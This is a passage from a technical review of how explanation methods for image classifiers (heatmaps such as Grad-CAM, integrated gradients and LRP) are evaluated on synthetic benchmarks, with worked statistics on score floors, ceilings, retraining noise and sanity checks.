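| Conditional 4 | with the large box: the letter is B; without it: the small box is present | 92.3% | 99% |

The groups allow researchers to check which rule a network learned. Kim and colleagues tested each network on new pictures from every group that its rule covers. If two groups differ only in the large box and the network outputs 1 for one group and 0 for the other, the box must be responsible. Overall accuracy would be a weaker check. Under the rule "both boxes", a network that ignored the small box would misclassify every picture in three groups but still get 75 per cent of a test set with equally sized groups right.

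This check worked better for the simple rules (third column of the table). Under the third conditional rule, the network got one picture in ten wrong in its worst group. For those pictures at least, the rule doesn't describe what the network did.

The reference answer for each group lists the objects to mark and the objects to avoid. Under "both boxes", a heatmap should mark both boxes when both are present and should never mark the letter. If only one box is present, the answer is 0 because the other is missing, so there is nothing to mark and the group doesn't count towards the main score.

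Kim and colleagues tested ten methods, 15 versions in all, and scored the maps in two ways. The first score is IoU, with 0.5 as the pass mark. They blur the heatmap and keep its $K$ brightest pixels, where $K$ is the number of pixels in the correct region. If $m$ of these fall inside the region, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{m}{2K - m}, \qquad \text{so} \quad \mathrm{IoU} \ge 0.5 \;\text{ when }\; m \ge \tfrac{2}{3}K$$

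For the large box, a method passes if at least 67 of its 100 brightest pixels are on it. Kim and colleagues call this lenient for such plain pictures, but it is also the usual standard for photographs.

The second score is the share of the heatmap's total that falls on the objects it should mark, with a separate share for the objects it should avoid. Kim and colleagues prefer it because IoU ignores values below the threshold. In their example, every pixel of the correct object has a value of 1, and every pixel of a wrong object has 0.8. IoU is a perfect 1 for the correct object and 0 for the wrong one, although the wrong object receives 24 per cent of the total and would also look bright to a person.

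Under the two simple rules, most methods put more than half of their total attribution on the correct object on average. The exceptions were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet. The only version that passed in every group containing both relevant and irrelevant objects was a variant of DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its value for a baseline image.

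Every method's average fell under the five complex rules. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP (which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer) still put just over half of their total attribution on the correct objects. Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP fell further. Every method's average IoU was below 0.5. The number of cases that passed in every group fell to one, a variant of LRP under "both boxes".

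### What the fall in scores has behind it

The obvious interpretation is that heatmaps can't handle rules that combine several regions, and the results for the second conditional rule support this. Most methods passed when only the small box appeared with the letter, which made the letter the object to mark, but all of them failed when the large box was present and the letter was irrelevant. We would expect this pattern from maps that favour the letter regardless of the rule. If so, even the passes don't show that the methods followed the rule.

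But the networks and the amount of training data changed along with the rules. Kim and colleagues used a larger network for the complex rules because smaller ones couldn't learn them almost perfectly. They also trained the networks for the conditional rules on 15,000 pictures per group, compared with 2,000 for the simple rules. They found the same fall when they repeated the experiment with two standard networks, AlexNet and VGG16, so network size probably doesn't explain it, though the amount of training data might.

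The complex rules also depend on a smaller object. The small box matters under all five complex rules but neither simple one. It has 16 pixels and the large box has 100, so a map that treats every white pixel alike puts little of its total on the small box. A designer could test the effect of object size by adding a third simple rule, "the small box is present", and comparing it with "both boxes".

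The black background also affects the ranking of the methods. With its usual black baseline, integrated gradients automatically gives every background pixel a score of zero. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad don't do this, and they are among the methods that failed under the simple rules. Even a copy of the picture, used as a heatmap, would put 100/116, or 86 per cent, of its total on the correct box under the one-box rule when both boxes are present and there is no letter. The same confound affects MNIST, a collection of white handwritten digits on black.

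Kim and colleagues then repeated the experiment with photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds. Scores in the worst group fell, and no method came close to the pass mark even under the simple rules. The complex rules still gave lower scores than the simple ones, but the gap was smaller, perhaps because scores under the simple rules were already low. Backgrounds of random noise lowered scores less than stadiums did.

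Kim and colleagues conclude that a method's scores on images with black backgrounds are roughly an optimistic upper bound on how well it can do on real images. Their results with stadium backgrounds support this for the methods tested, but don't establish it as a general rule. A network may use the stadium to classify the image, as it may use the smooth backgrounds in XAI-TRIS. In that case, the score is lower partly because the reference answer doesn't count the stadium as relevant.

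### When two correct methods give different answers

Combining features can make the reference answer unclear, even on a black background. Suppose a picture contains two boxes and the network outputs 1 or 0. Under an AND rule it outputs 1 only if both boxes are present, and under an OR rule one box is enough.

| Boxes in the picture | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0 | 1 |
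| Second only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

One way to measure a box's importance is to remove it from the picture with both boxes and see how much the output changes. Removing either box lowers the output by 1 under AND but changes nothing under OR, because the other box is still there.

The Shapley calculation adds the two boxes to an empty picture one at a time. It gives all the credit to the second box if the rule is AND, and to the first if the rule is OR. Averaging over the two orders gives each box half the credit under either rule.

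The gradient methods divide in the same way. To calculate a gradient, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ run from 0 (no box) to 1 (a fully white box), and write the rules as smooth functions:

$$f_{\text{AND}} = x_1 x_2, \qquad f_{\text{OR}} = x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$$

At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2 = 1$ under AND and $1 - x_2 = 0$ under OR. With the empty picture as the baseline, integrated gradients gives each box

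$$\int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2} \;\text{ (AND)}, \qquad \int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2} \;\text{ (OR)}$$

| Importance of each box when both are present | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Output lost by removing it | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |
| Integrated gradients | ½ | ½ |

All of these calculations are correct. Under AND, all four maps mark both boxes equally, so a score based on location is the same for all of them. Under OR, two are blank. SMERF has no OR rule, and a designer who added one would have to decide whether the correct map shows both boxes or nothing.

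Which method is better depends on the claim being evaluated. An engineer who wants to stop a network from answering 1 needs to block only one box under AND but both under OR. Removal scores distinguish these cases, but Shapley values don't. If the engineer instead wants to know which objects count as evidence, Shapley values are better, because removal scores give a useless blank map under OR.

Conditional rules create a similar problem within SMERF. For example, the correct label under the second conditional rule is 0 for a picture with the large box and the letter B but no small box. The reference answer is the large box alone, which agrees with the removal test because removing the large box changes the output to 1, while removing the letter leaves it at 0.

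The Shapley calculation also needs the output for an empty picture, but the rule doesn't cover empty pictures and the training set had none. Call this unknown output $u$. Adding the letter first changes the output by $1-u$, and adding it after the box changes nothing. Adding the box first changes the output by $-u$, and adding it after the letter changes it by $-1$. The averages are

$$\text{letter: } \frac{1-u}{2}, \qquad \text{large box: } -\frac{1+u}{2}$$

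If $u$ is 1, the box gets all the importance. If $u$ is 0, the letter and the box get equal amounts with opposite signs, and a perfect Shapley map puts only half of its absolute total on the "correct" object. The map would then narrowly miss the pass mark because of the network's response to a picture that was not in its training data.

Under this rule, 13 of the 15 versions tested scored lowest in this group. Most attributed more to the letter than to the box, which the Shapley calculation doesn't predict for any $u$ between 0 and 1. The reference answer is therefore unlikely to account for all of the low scores, but it could still account for a large part of them, because many methods explain a network's raw class scores, for which $u$ can lie outside that range.

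### What the other parts do to the scores

Image size matters mostly because it affects how large the relevant region is relative to the map's resolution. A typical network for 224 by 224 pixel images ends in a 7 by 7 grid, as Domeniconi and colleagues note, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. SMERF's large box would fill about a tenth of one cell, and a Grad-CAM map from that layer could not outline it. An earlier layer may have a 56 by 56 grid, but maps from early layers tend to be noisier. A designer who raises the image size should therefore state which layer the maps come from, because a method may otherwise score poorly only because of the layer chosen.

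IoU also drops more for the same position error when the region is small. If a mask of the right size and shape is one pixel too far right and one pixel too low, the large box scores 81/119, or 0.68, while the small box scores 9/23, or 0.39, and fails. The designer can instead measure the share of the heatmap that falls inside a slightly enlarged region, or score detail separately.

Clutter can be irrelevant objects or a busy background. In SMERF, each additional object lowered the share of the explanation that fell on the correct objects, even when the rule stayed the same, so clutter reveals methods that mark whatever stands out. Objects are safer to add because the designer can remove them one at a time and check that the classifier's output doesn't change. A busy background is harder to remove without leaving a strange picture. Any such background should at least be equally common in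 every class, as in Domeniconi and colleagues' cartoon scenes.

Clutter can also make the reference answer more secure. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses rendered scenes of 3 to 10 objects, often close together or partly hidden. A network could recognise a lone object by the empty space around it, but in a crowded scene it has to rely on the object itself.

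The same benchmark lets researchers vary the number of relevant regions without changing the pictures. It has 10,000 scenes, with 39,761 simple questions that concern one object and 100,000 complex questions for which several objects can matter. But the complex questions also require counting and comparing, so a difference in scores between the two sets wouldn't show the effect of the number of regions alone. The chance score also rises with the number of relevant objects. In a scene with ten objects of equal size, a map that marks them all equally puts 10 per cent of its total on the right place if one object is relevant, and 50 per cent if five are. A method could therefore score higher on the complex questions without being any better at locating the relevant objects.

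The more similar two classes are, the smaller the part of the object that distinguishes them. SMERF's letters, A and B, differ almost everywhere, so the whole letter is a reasonable reference. If the letters were O and Q, the network might use only the tail of the Q. A heatmap of the tail would then be correct but have a low IoU with the whole letter. Similar classes also lower the network's accuracy, which weakens the evidence that it learned the intended rule. People find it harder to tell what a marked region shows, too. A low score on very similar classes is therefore among the hardest to interpret.

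A larger network can learn more complicated rules, but it can also learn more rules that fit the same labels, so the designer has to check more combinations of features. Network size also affects the explanation methods, since maps from the last layer become coarser as networks get deeper, and methods that run the network thousands of times become slow.

### Forty points and a million pixels

The smallest tasks are attractive because anyone can run them. *SVEA*, by Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and Plataniotis, replaces images with 40-point signals from the MNIST-1D dataset. Each signal contains one of ten short patterns, one for each digit, which is shifted, distorted and surrounded by noise. The network has 13,960 parameters and reaches 87.7 per cent accuracy. The whole benchmark runs in minutes without a graphics card.

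To score a method, Sattarzadeh and colleagues find the highest point of its heatmap for each signal and extract the 12 points of the signal around it. They train a linear classifier on these pieces from 4,000 signals and measure its accuracy on pieces from another 1,000. A linear classifier can't recognise a pattern whose position varies between signals, so on whole signals it reaches only 29.7 per cent. If the method finds the pattern, the pieces line up and the accuracy rises. They also score the method by how much confidence the original network loses when it receives only the piece.

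| Method | Accuracy of the linear classifier | Confidence lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 32.7% | 29.5% |
| XGrad-CAM | 39.3% | 24.7% |
| Score-CAM | 42.1% | 27.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 47.6% | 26.2% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 59.0% | 17.8% |
| SISE | 61.5% | 12.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 65.1% | 9.9% |
| RISE | 66.4% | 7.6% |

The differences are large, and the two scores agree on the top four methods and on the worst. But the first score may reflect only the pattern and not the network, since a program that found the pattern and centred it every time could also do very well without using the network.

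The small scale also removes some difficulties that separate methods on photographs. The network's last layer has 25 channels with one value for each of the 40 points, so Grad-CAM doesn't have its usual coarse grid. Sattarzadeh and colleagues warn that performance may change on larger tasks. They expect RISE, which ranked first, to spread importance over the whole of a large image and to run extremely slowly. They also cite earlier work in which integrated gradients, which ranked second, failed on the abstract features of large networks. SVEA is useful for finding programming errors and for rejecting methods that can't locate a pattern even under these conditions, but its ranking is a poor guide to how methods compare on photographs.

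Machiraju, Plevritis and Mallick, in *A Dataset Generation Framework for Evaluating Megapixel Image Classifiers & their Explanations*, go to the other extreme. Tissue-sample and satellite images can have millions of pixels, too many for most networks to process at once. Researchers usually cut the image into patches, give each patch the label of the whole image, and train the network on the patches. The MISO generator produces synthetic grey images of this size in six scenarios, with about 100 images each for training and testing. A seventh set comes from cell outlines in 184 lung cancer images.

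Machiraju and colleagues compared two networks, VGG-19 and a version with an attention mechanism, which learns to weight parts of its input. They averaged each network's heatmap over every patch and compared the result with the region that should matter. The F-measure is calculated after a threshold turns the map black and white, and is highest when the map marks all of that region and nothing else. The average error measures the difference between the map and the region without a threshold.

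| What distinguishes the classes | F-measure, VGG-19 | F-measure, with attention | Average error, VGG-19 | Average error, with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or white objects | 0.475 | 0.609 | 0.427 | 0.430 |
| Darker or lighter objects | 0 | 0.585 | 0.413 | 0.412 |
| Shape of the object | 0 | 0.627 | 0.394 | 0.391 |
| Black or white dots | 0 | 0.691 | 0.206 | 0.205 |
| Dark circles inside the object | 0 | 0.350 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
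| One large shape or many small copies | 0 | 0.664 | 0.331 | 0.313 |
| Type of lung cancer | 0 | 0.390 | 0.660 | 0.660 |

Machiraju and colleagues conclude that the network with attention identifies the important objects in all seven cases, while VGG-19 does so in only one. The F-measures show this, but the two networks have almost the same average error. The network with attention also had an advantage, because the table gives the better result from its two kinds of map.

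The threshold may explain much of the difference. It keeps only patches whose value is more than twice the map's average. A perfect map would be 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. If the object fills a share $q$ of the picture, the map's average is $q$ and the threshold is $2q$, so no patches are kept when the object fills half the picture or more. VGG-19 scored exactly zero on every test image, which suggests that its maps lost all their patches in this way, although the network may also have spread importance too evenly.

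The reference answer is doubtful as well. In the scenario where the classes differ in shape, all the objects are white, so a patch from the middle of one looks the same in both classes. Only patches from the edge help distinguish the classes, but the reference covers the whole object. Machiraju and colleagues observed that the network with attention was less confident about patches from the middle and seemed to rely on edges. If so, a faithful heatmap would also emphasize the edges, and it would score lower for doing so. Machiraju and colleagues say that they measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

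A low score on MISO could come from the network, the explanation method, the threshold, the reference or the practice of giving every patch the label of its image. This makes MISO less suitable for comparing explanation methods, though it is still useful for its stated purpose of choosing a network whose maps people will find sensible. The size of its images also does not make them realistic, as Machiraju and colleagues concede about the six synthetic scenarios.

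### Raising one part at a time

A designer should start with the simplest task on which the claim could fail, which is often not the simplest task available. For example, a picture with one box can't refute the claim that method X shows both cues when a network needs two together. Tests of that claim should start with two boxes on a plain background under an AND rule. Tests of a claim about fine detail should start with a small region, but the rule can be as simple as "the box is present".

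Before comparing methods at this level, the designer checks the network on every group of pictures, as Kim and colleagues did, and works out what each definition of importance would mark. If the definitions disagree, the designer has to state which one the claim uses. Failure at this level counts against a method unless there is a good explanation, such as a black cue that integrated gradients can't mark with a black baseline. Passing only qualifies a method for the next level of testing.

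Next, the designer makes one part of the task more complex and holds the rest fixed. In the example, the first change could be an irrelevant letter, followed by a textured background, a smaller second box and a larger network. If a harder rule needs a larger network or more training data, the designer should retrain on the easier rule with the same network size and amount of data, so that only the rule differs. The designer should also recalculate the score for an uninformative map at each step, because it depends on the number and size of the relevant regions.

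Changing one part at a time requires much less training than trying every combination. With six parts at two levels each, it takes seven tasks instead of 64, or 35 training runs instead of 320 if the designer trains five networks per task. But it can miss parts that cause a method to fail only when combined. For instance, a method may work with a small box or with a stadium, but not with a small box in a stadium. Adding one task that combines the parts most important to the claim is a reasonable compromise.

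When a score falls, the designer looks for the cause before going on. Suppose a method puts 70 per cent of its total on the two boxes when the background is black, and 40 per cent when it is a stadium. The designer first checks whether the network still follows the rule in every group, since Kim and colleagues' network for this rule dropped to 93 per cent accuracy on stadiums. The designer then keeps the boxes where they are and swaps in other stadiums. If the output hardly changes and the network still follows the rule, the boxes remain the right answer and the method is probably at fault. If the output changes a lot, the network is using the background, and the brightness the method put on the grass may be correct.

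In that case the designer can try to fix the task, for example by training the classifier on more varied stadiums. If that fails, the comparison of methods should stop at the black background, the last level at which a low score counted against the method. Results from harder tasks can still show how well a particular classifier and method work together, which may be all a buyer of both needs to know.

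## Testing whether a task separates the methods

A task can have a sound reference answer and still be useless for comparing explanation methods. Every method may get nearly the same score, or their ranking may change with a detail unrelated to the methods, such as the colour used to fill deleted pixels. A designer can test for both problems with null methods, a few retrained networks and some changes of settings. These tests take much less work than a full comparison that turns out to be worthless.

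### Room between floor and ceiling

The floor of a task is the score that a null method gets, such as a random map. Suppose the relevant region fills a fraction $a$ of the picture, and a random mask marks an equal area. On average they share $a^2$ of the picture and together cover $2a - a^2$, so the expected IoU is about

$$\frac{a^2}{2a - a^2} = \frac{a}{2-a}$$

The IoU expected by chance is 0.05 when the region fills a tenth of the picture and 0.33 when it fills half. An IoU of 0.35 is therefore a good result on small objects but hardly better than chance on large ones. The chance level also depends on the score used. For the share of the heatmap's total that falls inside the region, it is $a$, the fraction of the picture that the region fills.

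Random masks are easy to beat because a method can exploit the layout of real pictures without using any information about the classifier. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. If the relevant region is a square at the centre of every picture, a central disc of the same area has an IoU of 0.83 with it, whatever the size of the square. An edge detector does well when the relevant object has the sharpest outlines in the picture. A blank map does well when the score penalises brightness outside a small region, as one score did with Casper and colleagues' triggers. The designer should run a random map, an edge detector, a blank map and a central blob, and treat the best of their scores as the one a method has to beat. If the blob scores too well, moving the objects to random positions lowers its score. Adding irrelevant objects with equally sharp outlines lowers the edge detector's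 score.

The ceiling is the best achievable score, and it is rarely 1. On the chest X-rays, a second group of radiologists reached an IoU of at most 0.72 with the first group's outlines. In a constructed task, the designer can estimate the ceiling by processing the reference answer in the same way as the heatmaps. For Grad-CAM, this means shrinking the correct region to a 7 by 7 grid, stretching it back to full size, applying the threshold and computing the score. If the result is 0.60, a Grad-CAM map that scores 0.50 is doing well. Removal tests have no known ceiling because nobody knows the best order for deleting pixels, but the designer can find a score that is at least attainable by repeatedly deleting whichever remaining patch lowers the class score most.

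In an invented example, the objects fill 30 per cent of the picture. The random floor for IoU is 0.3/1.7, or about 0.18, and the ceiling is 0.72, the score a second group of annotators reaches. Method A has an average IoU of 0.42 and method B has 0.39. Both scores are well clear of the floor and the ceiling, so the task could separate the methods. However, the gap of 0.03 is only about 6 per cent of the range between floor and ceiling, which is small enough to be noise.

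### Noise from pictures and noise from training

Suppose the designer tested A and B on the same 256 pictures with one network. Suppose also that the difference between their scores varies from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error of the average difference is $0.20/\sqrt{256} = 0.0125$, so a gap of 0.03 between their average scores is 2.4 standard errors. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large less than 2 per cent of the time.

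The calculation uses the difference between the methods' scores on each picture because some pictures are hard for both methods. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, a designer who treated them as coming from two separate sets of pictures would get a standard error of 0.022. The gap would then be 1.4 standard errors, and the designer would conclude that it meant little.

The designer now trains the same network four more times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training pictures. The average differences for the five networks are 0.07, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 and −0.02. Their mean is still 0.03, but their standard deviation is 0.034, which gives

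$$t = \frac{0.03}{0.034/\sqrt{5}} \approx 2.0$$

Five networks give four degrees of freedom, so $t$ would have to exceed 2.78 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.07, so B may even be slightly better.

The test over pictures supports a claim about this one network on new pictures of the same kind. The test over networks supports a claim about other networks trained in the same way. A passes the test over pictures, which is all an engineer needs when choosing a heatmap for a wolf counter already in use. Calling A the better method in a paper would require passing the test over networks, which A fails. Neither test supports a claim about a different architecture or a different collection of pictures.

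Pooling all the results as if they were 1,280 independent pictures is a mistake, because the designer has only five networks to generalise from. Pooling shrinks the standard error to 0.0056, which makes the gap more than 5 standard errors. Adding pictures wouldn't help much, because it would reduce only the noise of 0.0125 in each network's average, which accounts for about a seventh of the variance between the five networks. Adding networks would help, and eight would be enough for significance if the mean and the spread stayed the same.

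Published comparisons often report uncertainty only across pictures. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, computed scores on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures and got averages with very narrow confidence intervals. They used a single network, as they point out, so the intervals don't cover the effect of retraining. Studies with people also sample participants. Colin and colleagues' analysis of variance, for example, compares groups of participants, so it supports a claim about other people but not about other classifiers.

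The risk of finding a false difference also grows with the number of methods. Ten methods make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would differ significantly at the 5 per cent level by chance. The Holm correction accounts for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next smallest with 0.05/44 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

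### Whether the order survives a change of settings

Every score has settings that the designer chooses largely arbitrarily. If a different choice reverses the ranking of the methods, the task hasn't separated them, even if the p-value is very small.

Tomsett and colleagues tested this for removal scores. They compared plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, DeepSHAP, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) and an edge detector. Their main score, AOPC, is a version of deletion that removes pixels one at a time, highest-ranked first, up to 100 of the 1,024 in a CIFAR-10 picture. It averages the loss of confidence, so higher is better. They also removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, in which case lower is better.

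When the highest-ranked pixels were deleted first, gradient times input scored best if the deleted pixels were filled with the dataset's average colour, and DeepSHAP scored best if they were filled with random colours. When the lowest-ranked pixels were deleted first, the methods ranked in the same order with both fills, but that order was roughly reversed. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input came last. Tomsett and colleagues explain that an edge detector gives low values to large areas of even colour, and painting over part of such an area removes little information. A method that ignores the network can therefore get an excellent score. The score also penalised methods that assign negative values, because their most negative pixels were deleted first. Those methods did worse than random deletion over all the pictures, but better than it on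 the 1,600 pictures that the network classified with a confidence of 0.8 or less.

To measure how consistent a score is, Tomsett and colleagues borrowed a statistic from psychological testing, Krippendorff's alpha. They treat each picture as a judge that ranks the methods, and compare the observed disagreement between the rankings, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

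Suppose three methods are ranked on each of three pictures. The order is A, B, C on two pictures and B, A, C on the third. Disagreement between two ranks can be measured by their squared difference. A's ranks are 1, 1 and 2, so its three pairs of ranks have squared differences of 0, 1 and 1, which average 2/3. The average is also 2/3 for B and is 0 for C, so $D_o$, the mean over the three methods, is 4/9. The average over all pairs of the nine ranks is 1.5, so alpha is $1 - 0.44/1.5 = 0.70$. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable, so a single swap in this small example brings alpha close to that threshold.

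The table shows alpha for three scores on CIFAR-10. "Single-pixel correlation" compares each pixel's heatmap value with the drop in confidence when only that pixel changes.

| Score | Average colour, with edge detector | Average colour, without | Random colour, with edge detector | Random colour, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, highest-ranked first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, lowest-ranked first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
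| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

All the values are low. In the top row, including the edge detector raises alpha because it scores badly on nearly every picture. Designers should therefore leave null methods out when reporting alpha, since including them makes the ranking of the real methods look more consistent than it is.

Tomsett and colleagues conclude that average scores are an unreliable guide to how methods will do on future pictures, which is right for any single picture but too strong for averages. In the invented example, if the differences follow a normal curve, A beats B on only 56 per cent of pictures, and alpha for the two methods is about 0.01. With 10,000 pictures, the same gap of 0.03 would be 15 standard errors. A would then be reliably better on average with this network, but the gap would still be almost useless for predicting which heatmap is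 better for the next picture. Alpha is therefore the right statistic for a doctor who looks at one scan at a time, while a claim about averages needs the confidence interval.

Fresz and colleagues adapted the same reliability tests for their benchmark. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes training the classifier differently to raise alpha. This may improve the benchmark, but the results then describe classifiers trained that way, and users' classifiers may not be.

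In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues applied 14 scores to nine attribution methods and three null methods: a random map, an edge detector and a central blob. They used 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. None of the scores meant to measure faithfulness ranked all three null methods low for every network and dataset. Two removal scores ranked the random map well with a ResNet-50. Another score, which counts how often the network's confidence rises as pixels are restored in order of importance, ranked the central blob best on one dataset and worst on the other.

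A null method can rank well even when the score is sound. The central blob never changes, so it should rank at the top on a test of whether maps stay stable under small changes to the image. The designer should write down beforehand where each null method ought to rank, given what the score is meant to measure.

Stassin and colleagues also recomputed the faithfulness scores with black, white and two kinds of random fill. For each pair of fills, they compared the two rankings of the methods using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau stayed above 0.85 for every pair only with a score based on deleting whole patches. With pixel-by-pixel deletion, it sometimes fell below 0.2.

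Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, came to the more favourable conclusion that the settings used for insertion and deletion change the scores but hardly change the ranking. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, they compared settings that differed in the fill (average colour, blur or noise) and in whether they changed single pixels or 9 by 9 blocks. The rank correlations between settings were 0.78 to 0.95 for insertion and 0.87 to 0.97 for deletion.

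The two studies probably correlate different things. Stassin and colleagues compare the methods' average scores, while Vandersmissen and Oramas appear to compare pictures within each method and then average the results. A picture that the network classifies very confidently tends to give a high area under the curve with any fill, so the ranking of pictures can stay the same across fills even when the ranking of methods changes. Such a picture has a large area under both the insertion and deletion curves, which counts as good for insertion and bad for deletion. This may also explain why Vandersmissen and Oramas found that heatmaps with good insertion scores tended to have bad deletion scores, with correlations between −0.64 and −0.72, which they take as a sign that the two scores rest on opposite ideas of a good explanation. The comparison across methods is the relevant one for a designer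 who wants to know whether the ranking of methods is stable.

Heatmap processing is another setting that can change the scores. When Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred SmoothGrad's maps, its insertion score improved from 0.39 to 0.57, while its deletion score got slightly worse, from 0.101 to 0.109. Its ROAD score, where lower is better, fell from 0.447 to 0.185, moving it from last to third among eight methods. Blurring adds no information about the network, so if a comparison blurs only some methods' maps, the differences in score may come from the blur rather than the methods. A designer can run the comparison once with every map blurred and once with none, and claim only the differences that appear in both runs.

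### Does the map depend on the network at all?

Even a large and stable difference between methods' scores may come from the task. If the relevant object is always the most conspicuous thing in the picture, a method that marks conspicuous things will score best without explaining the classifier. The obvious test is to change the network, keep the picture the same and see whether the heatmap changes. The best-known version of this test led to a long dispute over whether its results were due to the methods or the task.

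In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues noticed that an edge detector produces images much like the heatmaps of several popular methods. They proposed two tests. The first resets the network's weights to random values, block by block from the output layer down, and compares each new heatmap with the original. The second shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. This network has learned nothing about how the pictures relate to their true labels, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

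Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed even after every weight was randomized. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods that fail are unfit for tasks that depend on what the model has learned, such as debugging.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. When the researchers kept the sign of each pixel's score, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they reset the top layers. But the bird in one picture remained recognisable after they had reset many blocks if they took absolute values. Both methods multiply by the pixel's distance from black (the usual baseline), so part of the picture appears in the map whatever the weights are. For a white digit on a black background, new weights can change the size and sign of the scores for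 the digit's pixels, but the background pixels always score zero.

### The objection that the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that a useful explanation has to depend on the model, but they object to the pictures used to test this. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a correct heatmap of a trained network marks the digit. An untrained network also responds to the digit, because even random weights react to the contrast between white and black, so a correct heatmap of that network marks the digit too. The two maps look alike even though both are correct. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that ImageNet has a similar effect, because most of its pictures show one centred object that matches the label.

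They put the argument in causal terms. The aim is to measure how much the choice of network affects the heatmap. But the task influences both sides of the comparison, since it determines what the trained network learns and also which pictures the test uses. To separate the effect of the network from the effect of the task, one has to compare trained and untrained networks within each of several tasks and then average:

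$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[ S(x; M_t) - S(x; M') \big] \Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S(x; M_t)$ is the heatmap of picture $x$ for $M_t$, a network trained on task $t$; $M'$ is the untrained network; and the last factor is the probability that a picture like $x$ comes from task $t$. The 2018 test corresponds to a sum over only ordinary tasks.

Yona and Greenfeld call this confounding, which is slightly misleading because Adebayo and colleagues replaced the network themselves and kept the picture fixed, so they did measure the effect of the replacement on MNIST. The weak step is inferring that a replacement with no effect on this task has no effect on any task. Whatever the problem is called, the practical advice is to test on tasks where the trained and untrained networks ought to give different maps.

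Yona and Greenfeld built three such tasks. In the first, they took half the MNIST digits, deleted the bottom half of each, and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. For a whole digit, guided backpropagation produced clearly different maps for this network and for an untrained one. In the second, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition, each to 99 per cent accuracy. The maps marked the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. The third task put two small photographs side by side in random order, for example an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from a fixed group of five classes that included espresso but not baboon. A ResNet-18 reached about 77 per cent accuracy, and its maps marked only the espresso, while an untrained network's maps marked both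 photographs.

Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on all these tasks. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check gives no reason to prefer either method, and that it may be too weak, when done properly, to separate the many existing methods.

Their evidence is a few example maps, not a score over many pictures. The examples are clear enough to refute the claim that guided-backpropagation maps never depend on the model, but they don't show that the maps usually do. In Yang and Kim's benchmark, for example, guided backpropagation traced the pasted dog even for the network that classified scenes. The 2018 result also still holds for the pictures it used. A guided-backpropagation map of an ordinary photograph is little evidence that the network was trained at all, even though the method might reveal more in a photograph with a baboon beside the espresso.

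### Noise passes the check

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) shows that two kinds of test rank guided backpropagation differently. It does worse than gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients when the network's weights are random. But it clearly beat those methods on three networks in a removal test that replaced patches of the picture with blurred copies. Removal tests have their own faults, so this conflict alone doesn't show which test is wrong. Binder and colleagues also give two arguments that don't depend on removal.

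The first concerns the measure of similarity. For two maps $A$ and $B$, the structural similarity (SSIM) contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. The check rewards low similarity, so a random map passes with an excellent score. Stassin and colleagues found the same in practice, as their random map ranked well on the check while the edge detector and the blob ranked badly. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, so some of their success may be due to speckle.

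The other argument is that resetting the top layers changes the network less than one might expect. If the intact lower layers don't respond to a smooth lake surface, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful heatmap leaves the lake dark before and after the reset. Some networks, such as ResNets, also have skip connections that carry signals past a layer unchanged. After the researchers reset one layer of a ResNet-34, its class scores were still clearly correlated with the original scores. If a reset hardly changes the network, a faithful heatmap shouldn't change much. Binder and colleagues conclude that the check is unsuitable for ranking methods, though they don't dispute that explanations should depend on the model.

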